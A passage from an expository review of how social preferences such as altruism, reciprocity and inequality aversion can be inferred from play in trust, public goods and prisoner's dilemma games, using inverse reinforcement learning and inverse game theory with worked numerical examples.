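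| Rounds in the game | Players | Group size | Share who were Switchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,110 | 10, 40 or 100 | 41% |
| 10 | 362 | 4 | 34% |
| 20 | 498 | 3 to 5 | 10% |
| 30 | 968 | 4 | 0% |

The 7-round games supplied 456 of the 628 Switchers. Hausladen and colleagues note that averages in these games were unusually uniform because some of the groups were very large. If each person's contribution typically varied by 35 percentage points around a common average, independently of the others, the average of three other players would typically vary by 20 points, but the average of 99 others would vary by only 3.5. That is less than a fifth of the width of one of the model's five ranges. With so little variation in the average, even a strongly reciprocal player's contributions would show little correlation with it.

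Group size cannot explain the 123 Switchers in the four-player games. But even there, a low correlation with the others' average contribution does not rule out that a player is responding to them. Suppose a player contributes everything after the average has risen and nothing after it has fallen. Over nine rounds, the others contribute an average of 58, 54, 56, 50, 52, 46, 48, 42 and 44% of the maximum. The average alternately falls and rises, so she switches every time. All her choices respond to the group, yet the correlation between her contributions and the level of the average is only 0.22. All nine averages also lie between 40% and 60%, so the model records the same state throughout and can explain her behaviour only as a series of unprompted changes of intention.

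*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Schubert and Engel, 2025), an earlier draft of the same work, acknowledges that a participant's decisions may react to her experience of other people's choices. Her decisions could also depend on what she expects others to do next, which the state does not include. *Estimating Grouped Patterns of Heterogeneity in Repeated Public Goods Experiments* reports that a rather large proportion of players in a repeated game matched, almost one for one, what they believed others would give. Some of these players would have counted as free riders under the traditional types.

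Small changes in a person's beliefs could make her switch often between giving everything and giving nothing, even if her preferences stay the same. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* models how cooperation might evolve. Its players value another's payoff in proportion to how strongly they believe that the other is cooperating in the same way. Suppose a player's weight on the others' money is 0.7 times that belief. In the four-player game above, she contributes if the weight exceeds 0.5, so her belief has to be above about 71%. If her belief moves between 65% and 75% from round to round, she will keep switching. A learner with two reward functions would infer two intentions from her behaviour, although she has a single utility function.

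Many Switchers may also have been choosing more or less at random. They changed intention in 39% to 48% of rounds. At exactly 50%, the current intention would not help predict the next one, and the model would make the same predictions as one in which the player tosses a coin each round to choose between two ways of playing. Hausladen and colleagues interpret the switching as continuous experimentation rather than noise, but they also attribute the model's poorer fit for this group to highly random behaviour, with people alternating unpredictably between extremes.

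The statistical case for a second intention is mixed too. Adding it improved the model's predictions on data it had not been trained on, but worsened the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters, by 75 points. By that score alone, a single reward function would be better.

Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience when a partner stops cooperating, because Switchers often come back. Whether this is good advice depends on why people switch. If they switch regardless of what the group does, patience will usually work. If they respond to rises and falls in the others' contributions, they will come back only when the others contribute more, and partners who merely wait could wait a long time. A model in which the chance of changing intention depended on the group's recent contributions could help distinguish these explanations. An experiment would be more convincing,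 for instance one in which a computer raised and lowered the others' contributions at random.

### Inferring motives from a single choice

People regularly guess each other's motives from much less evidence than this. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models how they do it, using the British game show Golden Balls. Two contestants talk and then secretly choose Split or Steal. If both split, they share the pot equally. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about money never does worse by stealing, but real contestants split about half the time.

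Houlihan and colleagues showed online observers of the game what one contestant had chosen and how large the pot was, and asked them what the contestant wanted and what he had expected the other player to do. The model infers the same things by working backwards from a theory of how contestants choose. In the simpler version, a contestant values money, dislikes ending up with more than the other player, and dislikes ending up with less. He has some belief about how likely the other player is to split, and chooses by softmax.

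A simplified example shows why a contestant's belief about the other player matters. The pot is $100, and the contestant counts each dollar of unfair advantage as a loss of 80 cents and each dollar of disadvantage as a loss of 30 cents. If he thinks there is a three in four chance that the other player will split, splitting is worth 30 to him and stealing is worth 15. If he thinks the chance is only one in four, splitting is worth −10 and stealing is worth 5. His choice therefore depends on how much he trusts the other player. A learner that left out his belief would infer from his stealing that he cared little about fairness, when he may only have been afraid of losing everything.

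He also looks reciprocal, since he splits only with people he expects to split with him, but his preferences depend only on who ends up with what. Public goods games can cause the same confusion because players choose without knowing what the others will do in that round. In the trust game, A has already moved when B chooses, so B runs no risk of exploitation. Fear of exploitation therefore cannot explain why B treats a willing A differently from one who had no choice.

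Houlihan and colleagues then added reputation, because contestants choose in front of a television audience. In this version, the contestant imagines what an observer would infer from his choice about how much he cares about money and fairness. He also considers how much he minds what the observer will think. Suppose he counts each dollar of unfair advantage as a loss of only 60 cents, still counts disadvantage at 30 cents, and thinks the other contestant is equally likely to split or steal. Splitting is then worth 10 to him and stealing 20. He will steal in private, but he will split on television if looking fair to the audience is worth more than 10 to him. Someone acting on his behalf would need to know which of his motives the choice reflected.

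Observers and the model made similar inferences from the same choices. Both inferred that a contestant who split cared less about money, was more averse to taking unfair advantage and was more confident that the other would split. They inferred that a contestant who stole cared more about looking like a strong competitor who was hard to exploit.

Houlihan and colleagues also tested the model on emotions by asking observers how strongly a contestant would feel each of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt and relief, once he learned the outcome. The model predicted these ratings from the motives and expectations it had inferred. The full model scored 0.85 on a measure of agreement with the observers' ratings, where 1 is perfect. A version that made no inferences about the contestant from his choice scored 0.76, and one that accounted only for money scored 0.66.

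The observers in this test had also seen a photograph and a short description of each contestant, such as "Software engineer at Google". The three versions differed much more in how well they captured the effect of these details on the predicted emotions. The full model scored 0.44, compared with 0.09 for the version that ignored the contestant's choice and 0.12 for the one that considered only money. The results suggest that people use inferred social motives to predict how others will feel.

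These results do not show that the inferred motives are correct. Houlihan and colleagues say they were modelling people's intuitive theory of other minds and did not test its accuracy. They had no real motives to test it against, because they had made up the combinations of choices and pots that observers judged. Observers thought, for example, that the software engineer cared more about not being taken advantage of than a city councilman did. A model that agrees with them may be reproducing a stereotype. The model's starting assumptions about what contestants want and expect were also based on observers' ratings, so some of the agreement is unsurprising.

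The model of choice does not include intrinsic reciprocity or guilt aversion. A contestant's belief about the other player affects how likely he thinks each outcome is, but it does not make him want to reward or punish her. The model does predict, as observers did, that someone who steals from a person who split will feel guilty, but what the other player expected of him has no effect on his decision. Contestants often promise each other that they will split. If one of them keeps his word because he would hate to let the other down, the model will attribute his choice to a dislike of unequal outcomes or a concern for his reputation. If it attributes the choice to a dislike of unequal outcomes, it will also predict that he will split in a private game without promises, where he might well steal.

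*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) describes the general remedy. Its own model also infers preferences about who gets what, but the same method can be used with other theories of choice. The learner can infer guilt aversion if the theory lets people's utility depend on what they believe others believe, and reciprocity if utility depends on how two people have treated each other so far. To infer why the contestant keeps his promise, such a learner would need to consider what he had said to the other player and what he thought she expected of him.

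## Can inverse game theory recover what the players want?

Inverse game theory infers players' utilities from how they play by assuming how they respond to one another. Usually it assumes they are in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The learner then looks for utilities that would make the observed play an equilibrium. This works well for A, whose decision to trust depends on what she expects B to do, but it does not explain B's behaviour.

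### What A's trust reveals

Suppose a learner observes A choosing Trust and has to infer her altruism weight w. With no information about B, it might model his choice as a coin flip. Trust would then bring A 4 and B 10 on average, while Out brings each of them 5. A prefers Trust if 4 + 10w is at least 5 + 5w, so the learner infers that w is at least 0.2.

But A may know that most Bs share, and even a selfish A trusts if the chance of sharing is above 0.625. If p is that chance, the equilibrium condition uses its actual value and allows for any w:

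8p + w(12 − 4p) ≥ 5 + 5w, so w ≥ (5 − 8p)/(7 − 4p).

| How often Bs share | Lowest w at which A trusts |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 62.5% | 0 |
| 80% | −0.37 |

Where Bs share 80% of the time, trusting them is a good bet, so A's trust is compatible with altruism, selfishness or even moderate spite. The learner therefore infers less about A than the coin-flip learner did, but it no longer treats that trust as evidence of generosity.

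We can apply the same reasoning to the experiment in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, although the paper does not make this calculation. Half of the first movers gave up a certain $10 for the chance of $15, so under softmax choice they valued the two options equally, whatever β is. A learner that assumes second movers cooperate half the time infers a w of 0.11. One that uses the observed cooperation rate of 64% infers 0.02, which makes the first movers look almost selfish.

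The version with accidental reversals, in which 55% of second movers cooperated, offers a rough test. The coin-flip learner predicts that half of the first movers will still trust, because accidents do not make an indifferent person prefer either option. The equilibrium learner predicts that less than half will, and 35% if β is 1 per dollar. In fact, 34% trusted. The match is this close partly by luck, since β could have been different and the 64% comes from only 33 second movers. Their true cooperation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 80%, which would put w between 0.13 and −0.11.

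### Conditions for a whole game

In a larger game, the learner writes one inequality for every player and every alternative action. Each inequality requires that switching to that action would not raise the player's expected utility if everyone else behaved as before. Her expected utility is an average of her utilities for the possible outcomes, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown utilities and standard methods can solve them.

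*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) shows how to infer what players want from their behaviour in games where a small number of parameters describe everyone's utilities, such as network congestion games. The time needed grows polynomially with the size of the game's description. The method uses correlated equilibrium, which is more general than Nash equilibrium because it lets players coordinate through a shared signal. Drivers who obey a traffic light are in a correlated equilibrium if none of them would gain by ignoring it.

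The choice between the two kinds of equilibrium can greatly change the inferred utilities. Suppose two drivers often meet at a crossing. Half the time the first goes and the second waits, and half the time the reverse happens. Going first is worth 1 to a driver, waiting is worth 0 and a crash is worth −c. If the drivers are following a signal, any positive c explains why they never crash. But a learner that assumes they choose independently uses only the fact that each driver goes half the time. In a Nash equilibrium, a driver who sometimes goes and sometimes waits must be indifferent between the two, so 0.5 − 0.5c = 0 and the learner infers that c is 1, which makes a crash only as bad as going first is good.

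Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, note that people often violate the assumption that players act independently. They develop one method based on correlated equilibrium and another in which each player makes a softmax response to the other's last move. In simulated games and traffic, the methods differed in how easy they were to interpret and compute, and in the range of behaviour they could represent.

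### Allowing for inconsistent choices

A similar problem arises if A trusts 80% of the time and Bs share 80% of the time. In an exact Nash equilibrium, A would sometimes trust and sometimes choose Out only if she were indifferent between the two, so her w would have to be −0.37, which would make someone who usually trusts strangers look mildly spiteful.

Quantal response equilibrium avoids this by assuming that every player makes softmax choices against the others' actual behaviour. For A, this gives

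ln(P(Trust)/P(Out)) = β · (8p − 5 + w(7 − 4p)).

With β = 1 and both rates at 80%, the left side is 1.39 and the right side is 1.4 + 3.8w, so w is almost zero. Given the same 80% rate of trust, a coin-flip learner would infer that w is 0.48, which would mean A values a stranger's money nearly half as much as her own.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for such equations to have a single solution in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n actions, their choices provide m + n − 2 equations, one for each comparison between an action and that player's reference action. If d unknown parameters determine the payoffs, the solution is unique exactly when d of these equations are independent. With two actions each, there are two equations, but an unrestricted payoff table has four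 numbers. The designers then have to restrict the possible payoffs or accept that many tables fit.

The amount of noise in people's choices is also unknown. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that quantal response play is not enough to infer both how large the rewards are and how consistently people pursue them. Fixing the overall size of the rewards in advance solves this if the data also meet certain conditions. If the assumed size is wrong, the method still recovers the relative importance of different rewards.

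In the trust game, counting each unit of A's own money as 1 fixes the scale, but one rate of trust still gives only one equation for two unknowns, β and w. The same 80% implies a w of 0 if β is 1 and 0.36 if β is 0.5. Observing A with a second population of Bs would add another equation. If she trusts 27% of the time where Bs share half the time, the only solution is a β of 1 and a w of 0. This still assumes that money and altruism are her only motives, and separating altruism from other private rewards is a further problem.

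### Keeping every payoff that fits

Even noiseless data can't determine the players' payoffs uniquely, because payoffs of zero for every outcome fit any behaviour. The same problem arises when a learner observes only one person. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) therefore try to recover the feasible payoff set, which is all the payoffs consistent with the observed play. Designers can choose among these later, when they know what they need the payoffs for.

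Suppose A always trusts where Bs share 80% of the time. Her feasible set is then every w of at least −0.37. If the rate of sharing rises to 90%, the threshold for trusting falls to −0.65, so the learner can predict, without knowing her exact w, that she will still trust. If the rate falls to 50%, she trusts only if w is at least 0.2, and the learner cannot tell whether it is. A method that picks a single value of w would make a prediction in both cases, without showing that only the first is reliable.

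Barbara and colleagues show that estimating the feasible set can be impossible when players are in an exact Nash equilibrium. If A always trusts, her w can be anything from −0.37 upwards. If she chooses Out even once in a million times, she must be indifferent, so w can only be −0.37 and the feasible set shrinks from a range to a point. However many times the learner sees A trust, it cannot rule out that she chooses Out with some very small probability.

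The problem becomes solvable if every action a player uses has at least some known minimum probability. The learner first has to find out which actions each player uses. If the rarest one has a probability of 1%, it takes 299 observations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The learner then has to estimate how often players use each action. This takes more data when there are more actions, and halving the error takes about four times as many observations.

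Another solution is to accept approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount α by switching strategies. A player who chooses Out once in a million times then need not be exactly indifferent. But Barbara and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed grows as α shrinks, so assuming a nearly exact equilibrium still requires a lot of data.

### Cooperation without altruism

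So far, A and B have met only once. When people meet repeatedly, a learner that ignores future meetings can mistake strategic reciprocity for altruism.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0. When the other player cooperates, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other's by 3. A learner that treats each round as a separate game therefore infers from mutual cooperation that w is at least 2/3.

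Now suppose the players expect to meet again, and a payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now. Each plans to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect in every later round. A selfish player who keeps cooperating receives 3 per round, which is worth 3/(1 − γ). If she defects, she receives 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good if γ is 0.5 or more. The threat to defect in every later round is credible because once one player does so, the other does best to defect too.

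With an altruism weight, cooperation requires

w ≥ (2 − 4γ)/(3 − γ).

The minimum w for cooperation is 0.67 if the players ignore the future, 0.36 if γ is 0.25, zero if γ is 0.5 and −0.76 if γ is 0.9. The learner needs to know how much the players value the future before it can infer anything about their altruism from cooperation.

It also requires information about what each player expects after a defection. If two players always cooperate, they never carry out the threat to punish defection, so their record is identical to that of two people with a w of 0.7 who would have cooperated anyway. The equilibrium condition assumes what the players would have done after a defection, since the record doesn't show it. Accidental defections would provide some evidence. So would a round that both players know is the last, because cooperation there cannot come from fear of later punishment.

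*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) analyses this problem in games that move between states, using the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a market. The firm's choices reflect both its current profit and the value of its future position. Potential shaping leaves the firm's behaviour unchanged, as it did for the man in the park. If the firm's payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, observing it against more rivals does not remove this ambiguity. The learner also has to see how the firm behaves when the effect of its actions on the next state changes.

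### What different opponents add

Changing opponents helps with another ambiguity, because a player's choices reveal only an average over what the opponent might do.

Suppose two women play as A. The first cares only about money. The second also hates being cheated and enjoys mutual sharing, so she values Trust followed by Keep at −4 instead of 0, and mutual sharing at 9 instead of 8. If Bs share 80% of the time, Trust is worth 6.4 to both women. With β = 1, both trust 80% of the time, so we cannot tell them apart however much data we collect from this population. If Bs share only half the time, Trust is worth 4 to the first woman and 2.5 to the second, so the first trusts 27% of the time and the second 8%.

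Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a general version of this point for games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower makes a softmax response. They include an application to rangers who patrol against poachers. In some of these games, no method can reliably find a good policy for the leader by watching the follower respond to one fixed policy, even with unlimited data. The inferred reward explains the follower's behaviour under that policy but may wrongly predict the response to another.

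Bergerault and colleagues have the leader vary her policy on purpose. After every response, she estimates the follower's reward and chooses the next policy to reveal as much as possible about what remains uncertain. The loss from acting on the estimate then falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the hardest cases.

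In simulated anti-poaching games, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including some that were first shown equilibrium play. But the poachers were all simulated and followed the model of choice that the method assumes. The method's guarantee also requires a preliminary phase whose length can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards and the follower's consistency. Extending the method to games with several states is still an open problem.

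The opponents also have to differ enough. If the second population of Bs shares 81% of the time instead of 50%, the two women trust 81.5% and 82.2% of the time. Telling the women apart would then take roughly 10,000 choices, compared with about 20 when the rate is 50%. Liu and Lin also distinguish payoffs that the data could determine in principle from payoffs that anyone can measure in practice. For the simplest kind of dependence on a rival, they find that if the rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, about a hundred times as much data is needed.

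When there are two states and the rival has two actions, the learner needs to see three different rival policies and two different rules for how actions lead to the next state. It can then recover an unrestricted payoff function up to a constant, provided it already knows the discount rate and the form of the noise in the player's choices. The constant does not affect behaviour, but without it the learner cannot tell how well off the player is.

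Real markets may not provide this much variation. Liu and Lin examined 241 US airline routes on which both American and Southwest appear in the data. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so the data contained little evidence of how American behaves when it is absent. Even the most precisely measured effect that depended on the rival had an uncertainty interval about six times as wide as the observed range of behaviour. Narrowing the interval to the width of that range would take about 35 times as much information.

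### Paying players to reveal their preferences

An observer who can pay the players need not wait for informative opponents or assume that anyone is in equilibrium. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume only that players learn from experience well enough to have no regret in the long run. This means that a player's average payoff ends up no worse than if she had always chosen the single action that would have been best against the others' actual moves.

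With one player, the method works like a contest in which she tries to maximise her utility plus the payments, while the observer sets the payments to minimise that total. If coffee is worth one unit more to her than tea, the observer does best to pay her one unit more for tea, because any other difference would leave her better off with one drink than the other. When both sides learn from experience, the average payments converge on the ones that cancel out her preferences, so the observer can infer her preferences from the payments.

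Raising the payment for tea until she switches doesn't reliably show her current preference, because someone who learns from experience also responds to past payments. With several players, the observer also sends them private signals to learn about one player at a time. Halving the error takes about four times as many rounds, and the total payment needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

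Payments reveal only how much a player prefers one of her actions to another, given what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, they can show how much more a player values defecting than cooperating when her partner cooperates, but not how much she wants her partner to cooperate, because that part of her utility does not affect her choice.

The assumption of no regret also rules out the strategic cooperation described above. Regret compares a player's actions with alternatives while holding everyone else's moves fixed, so, as Bergerault and colleagues note, it ignores how others would react to a change of policy. By this measure, a selfish player who always cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 in every round, even though defecting would have ended the cooperation. An observer who assumes she has no regret must again conclude that her w is at least 2/3. Payments work for players who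 adapt to each other round by round, but not for players who cooperate because they fear retaliation.

### The same utilities, different behaviour

Two selfish players with a γ of 0.9 can keep cooperating, but they can also defect in every round, because neither gains by cooperating alone. If a learner treats each round as a separate game, it infers a w of at least 2/3 for a pair that cooperates and at most 1/4 for a pair that defects. Inverse game theory does better because it treats the rounds as one repeated game, in which selfish players could produce either record.

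This does not help the learner predict what a new pair of selfish players will do. According to *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the first fundamental difference from learning about one person is that different Nash equilibria can have very different values, whereas all the best policies for one person are equally good for her. Here, each player receives 3 per round in one equilibrium and 1 in the other. Barbara and colleagues warn that if a designer trains new policies on the inferred payoffs, the resulting equilibrium may perform arbitrarily badly in the real game.

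Pooling data from groups in different equilibria causes another error. If half the pairs always cooperate and half always defect, players and their partners each cooperate half the time on average. A learner given only these averages might wrongly infer that people choose at random.

Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a condition on players' costs that guarantees a single quantal response equilibrium. In their example of why multiple equilibria are a problem, two vehicles can avoid a collision in two ways but crash if each follows a different one. They choose subsidies and tolls that make a desired equilibrium the only one. This helps someone who can change the payoffs, but an observer cannot assume that the people she watches are playing a game with only one equilibrium.

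### When players expect the wrong thing

The equilibrium condition for A assumes that she knows the actual rate at which Bs share. Suppose Bs share 80% of the time, but a selfish A thinks they share half the time and so chooses Out. The learner, using the true rate, infers that her w is at most −0.37, meaning she would give up her own money to make strangers poorer, when she has only underestimated how often Bs share. She may never discover her mistake, because when she chooses Out she doesn't see what B would have done.

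The opposite mistake, overestimating how often B shares, makes A look kind. If Bs share half the time but a selfish A thinks they share 80% of the time, she trusts them. A learner that uses B's true rate of 50% then infers a w of at least 0.2, the same as if it had assumed B chose at random. Using B's true behaviour improves the inference only if A knows that behaviour too. The same caveat applies to the w of 0.02 inferred from the experiment, since the first movers may not have expected 64% of second movers to cooperate.

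Some methods allow for departures from equilibrium. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) add up how much each player could gain by switching to their best action while the others' actions stay fixed, and look for utilities that make this total as small as possible. In simulations of 20 firms competing in seven markets, the method remained accurate with noisy data, while a standard alternative produced degenerate estimates.

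This protects against scattered errors, but not against a shared false belief. Suppose everyone overestimates how often Bs share. A selfish A might then trust a B that shares only half the time, although she could gain 1 by switching to Out. A learner that minimises this gain can reduce it to zero by assigning her a w of 0.2 or more, so it will attribute her trust to altruism instead of optimism. Feik and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be perfect even when the inferred parameters are wrong. In this case, the learner would predict A's choices correctly until she found out how often Bs really share.

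### Why B's choices remain unexplained

B poses a different problem, because he doesn't have to guess what A will do and has no future dealings with her to protect. He shares after Trust but keeps in the control version. If his utility depends only on who ends up with what, the only altruism weight that fits both choices is exactly 0.5, the threshold at which he is indifferent between sharing and keeping. He could then just as well have made the opposite choice each time.

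If B shares 80% of the time after Trust and 20% of the time in the control, an exact Nash equilibrium still implies a w of 0.5, because indifference is compatible with any rate of sharing. Quantal response equilibrium implies weights of 0.67 and 0.33, the same as the learner that ignored A. Knowing how often As choose Trust does not help, because B still chooses between 8 for each of them and 12 for himself. If he shared more or less often when trust became rarer, no utility based only on outcomes could explain the change.

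Paying B would measure how strong his preference is in each version, but the payment could also change the preference. Suppose he is reciprocal, with a Y of 0.22, and thinks A puts the chance of sharing at one half. After Trust, sharing is worth 0.4 more to him than keeping, so a secret payment of 0.4 for keeping would make him indifferent. If A knows about the payment before she moves, and B knows that she does, her trust offers him more and is therefore kinder. If q stays the same, he then needs a payment of 0.71 to be indifferent. An observer who took this as the strength of his original preference would overestimate it by almost 80%.

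A learner could instead write B's equilibrium conditions using a utility that includes reciprocity or guilt. These conditions would contain q, the probability that B thinks A assigns to Share, and B's choices do not directly reveal q.

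## Does adding a concern for others' payoffs repair the inference?

One possible repair still makes B's utility depend only on how much each player ends up with, but replaces the single altruism weight with something more flexible, such as a dislike of inequality. The learner doesn't need to know what B believes. This corrects some of the errors that a fixed weight causes, but it cannot explain why B shares after Trust and keeps the money in the control, because he chooses between the same outcomes in both.

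### Disliking unequal outcomes

Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed one of the best-known formulas. It assumes that people dislike both having less than others and having more:

utility = own payoff − (dislike of being behind × shortfall) − (dislike of being ahead × lead).

If B shares after Trust, both players have 8, so sharing is worth 8 to him. If he keeps the money, he has 12 and the other player has nothing, so keeping is worth 12 minus 12 times his dislike of being ahead. He shares if that dislike is above 1/3. Now suppose he is the responder in an ultimatum game and the proposer offers him 2 out of 10. Accepting would leave him 6 behind, so it is worth 2 minus 6 times his dislike of being behind. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so he rejects if his dislike of being behind is above 1/3.

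If B has a value of 0.4 for both dislikes, he would therefore share after Trust and reject the low offer. No fixed altruism weight can produce both choices. But he would also share in the control, and he would reject an offer of 2 even if the proposer's only alternative had been to offer nothing.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, argue that the experiments behind such formulas could not separate a dislike of inequality from reciprocity. In the ultimatum game, for example, a responder can hurt the proposer only after receiving an offer he may resent, and hurting the proposer also makes the outcome more equal. They designed 29 simpler games, in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions. To compare theories, they wrote a person's utility as a weighted average:

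utility = weight × other's payoff + (1 − weight) × own payoff.

The weight can differ depending on whether the person is ahead or behind, and each theory puts different limits on the two values.

| Theory | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|
| People want to beat others | Zero or negative | No higher than when ahead |
| People dislike inequality | Between 0 and 1 | Negative |
| People want everyone to do well, especially whoever has less | Positive | Positive, but no higher than when ahead |

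Fehr and Schmidt's formula belongs in the middle row. The weight on the other person's payoff when ahead is the dislike of being ahead, and the weight when behind is minus the dislike of being behind.

The results favoured the last row. Few participants paid to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff, and only a minority lowered it even when doing so was free. About half accepted a small loss to give the other person a larger gain, even though this increased inequality. As long as the other person had not mistreated them, participants who were ahead put a large weight on that person's payoff on average, and those who were behind put a weight close to zero on it. Charness and Rabin do not claim to have ruled out a dislike of inequality, partly because people differ. Fehr and Schmidt had argued that their evidence could be explained if only 40% of people disliked inequality.

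The choice of theory affects what a system does on someone's behalf. Suppose a learner observes B rejecting low offers and infers that he dislikes having less than others, with a weight of 0.4. A system that used this weight to act for B would sometimes spend his money to make a richer neighbour poorer, as would one that used a negative altruism weight, even though B may only have wanted to punish unfair offers.

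### A search through 526 formulas

The standard formulas may just be too crude. *Inferring Hidden Motives* tests this with choices and predictions from 73 students. They took turns choosing between two ways of giving points to themselves and another student, and predicting what others would choose. Each option gave each of the two students a random number of points from 1 to 5. The recipient could not respond, so there was nothing to reciprocate within a round.

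The researchers switched 17 features on and off to create 526 utility functions, then ranked them with the Bayesian information criterion. The winning function has seven parameters:

utility = self-interest × (own gain)^a + altruism × (other's gain)^b − dislike of being behind × (shortfall)^c − dislike of being ahead × (lead)^c.

Each gain is what a person receives under one option minus what the same person would receive under the other. The exponents a, b and c allow a gain of 4 to count for more or less than four times a gain of 1.

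| Utility function | Rank out of 526 | Share of the possible improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-parameter function | 1 | 95% |
| Charness and Rabin, without reciprocity | 268 | 38% |
| Weighted sum of the two payoffs | 273 | 38% |
| Fehr and Schmidt | 292 | 33% |

In the last column, 100% means giving each student the best-fitting of the 526 functions. A plain weighted sum did better than Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which has no separate altruism term. On average, exponents improved the fit more than any other feature.

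The estimated dislike of being ahead averaged 0.26, compared with 0.05 for altruism and 0.02 for the dislike of being behind. The concern for others in this sample therefore came mostly from people who did not want to have more than the recipient. Such people stop giving once the recipient has caught up, but a learner with only a fixed altruism weight would wrongly expect them to continue.

A more flexible function takes more data to estimate, though. In simulations of people who each made 60 choices, the correlation between true and estimated parameters was 0.86 for altruism and 0.60 for the dislike of being ahead, but below 0.4 for two of the three exponents. A second function with a different structure also fitted 37 of the 73 students better than the function that performed best overall.

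The experiment does not fully exclude reciprocity, because students met the same people again with roles swapped and could return a generous choice. The researchers acknowledge that expecting to meet again probably made many students more cooperative. Some of the behaviour that the function represents as altruism may therefore be strategic.

However large the search, it cannot explain B's two choices, because all 526 functions depend only on the payoffs in the available options.

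### Inferring what people want and how much they care

In these experiments, researchers know how much money or how many points each person would get from each option. Outside the laboratory, a learner often has to find out what each person wants for themselves as well as how much they care about others. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer both. In their model, everyone has a private reward function and an altruism level, which is the same as the altruism weight w. With two people,

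reward = own private reward + w × the other person's private reward.

In larger groups, w multiplies the average of the others' private rewards. A person with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = −1 dislikes a gain to others as much as she values an equal gain of her own.

A small example, which does not come from their paper, shows the difficulty. Ann sometimes cooks for her flatmate Bob, who values a meal at 2. She cooks half the time, so with β = 1 cooking and not cooking must be worth the same to her. If x is how much she enjoys cooking and w is the weight she gives Bob's payoff, then x + 2w = 0. She may be selfish and indifferent to cooking (x = 0, w = 0), or she may find cooking a chore but do it because she cares about Bob (x = −1, w = 0.5). More observations of the same pair would not distinguish between these explanations.

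Suppose the learner also sees Ann living with Carol, who values a meal at 4. Ann cooks for her 73% of the time, so x + 4w = 1. The only solution to both equations is x = −1 and w = 0.5. The learner can find out what meals are worth to Bob and Carol from their own choices, including when they live together.

Villin and Dimitrakakis give a general version of this result. If the learner observes each person in two groups that differ enough, it can identify that person's altruism level exactly and their private rewards up to a constant. This needs only one more person than the game has players, so three people are enough for a two-player game. They assume that people play a quantal response equilibrium. They also assume that a person's actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two groups because of how the other members behave, which they say is hard to verify in practice.

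In an earlier version of the paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove this by supposing that the learner has the wrong altruism level for someone and asking what else could hide the error. A change to Ann's enjoyment of cooking could hide it when she lives with Bob, but a different change would be needed when she lives with Carol. The proof assumes this is true whenever partners behave differently, which is not always the case. If Bob and Carol behaved differently in other ways but both valued a meal at 2, the two equations would have the same left-hand side, and the learner could not separate Ann's enjoyment from her altruism by observing her cooking.

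The inferred altruism also depends on the assumption that people know each other's private rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable for people who are familiar with each other. If Ann wrongly thought that Carol valued a meal at only 2, Ann would cook for her half the time. A learner given the true value of 4 would infer that Ann was selfish and indifferent to cooking.

The learner also assumes that everyone has the same β, which it needs in order to compare one person's rewards with another's. Suppose Carol's β, which measures how consistently she chooses, is really 2, but the learner assumes that it is 1. Her choices then look as if she valued a meal at 8, and the learner underestimates Ann's altruism, inferring that her w is 0.17 instead of 0.5.

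### Results with simulated people

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on randomly generated three-player games with 512 states. The players were drawn from four simulated people, so the learner could see four different groups of three. The best method first works out which policies could have produced the observed behaviour. It then favours rewards under which each person's policy is close to a softmax response to everyone else's.

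On a scale where random guessing would score about 1, the best method's error in the altruism levels was 0.024 when the data covered all four groups and 0.352 when the same total amount of data covered only one. The other method, which computes an equilibrium for each set of rewards it considers, scored 0.040 with all four groups and 0.059 with one. So in these games, the benefit of seeing several groups depended heavily on the method. In four-player games, the other method became less accurate as the amount of data grew.

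Villin and Dimitrakakis also adapted two existing methods to the same reward model, but gave them data from only one group. One scored 0.855, hardly better than guessing, and the other scored 3.313, much worse than guessing. All the simulated people had a single altruism level and followed the assumed model of choice, so the results show how well the methods work when the model is right.

### Why a kinder AI may not help its partner

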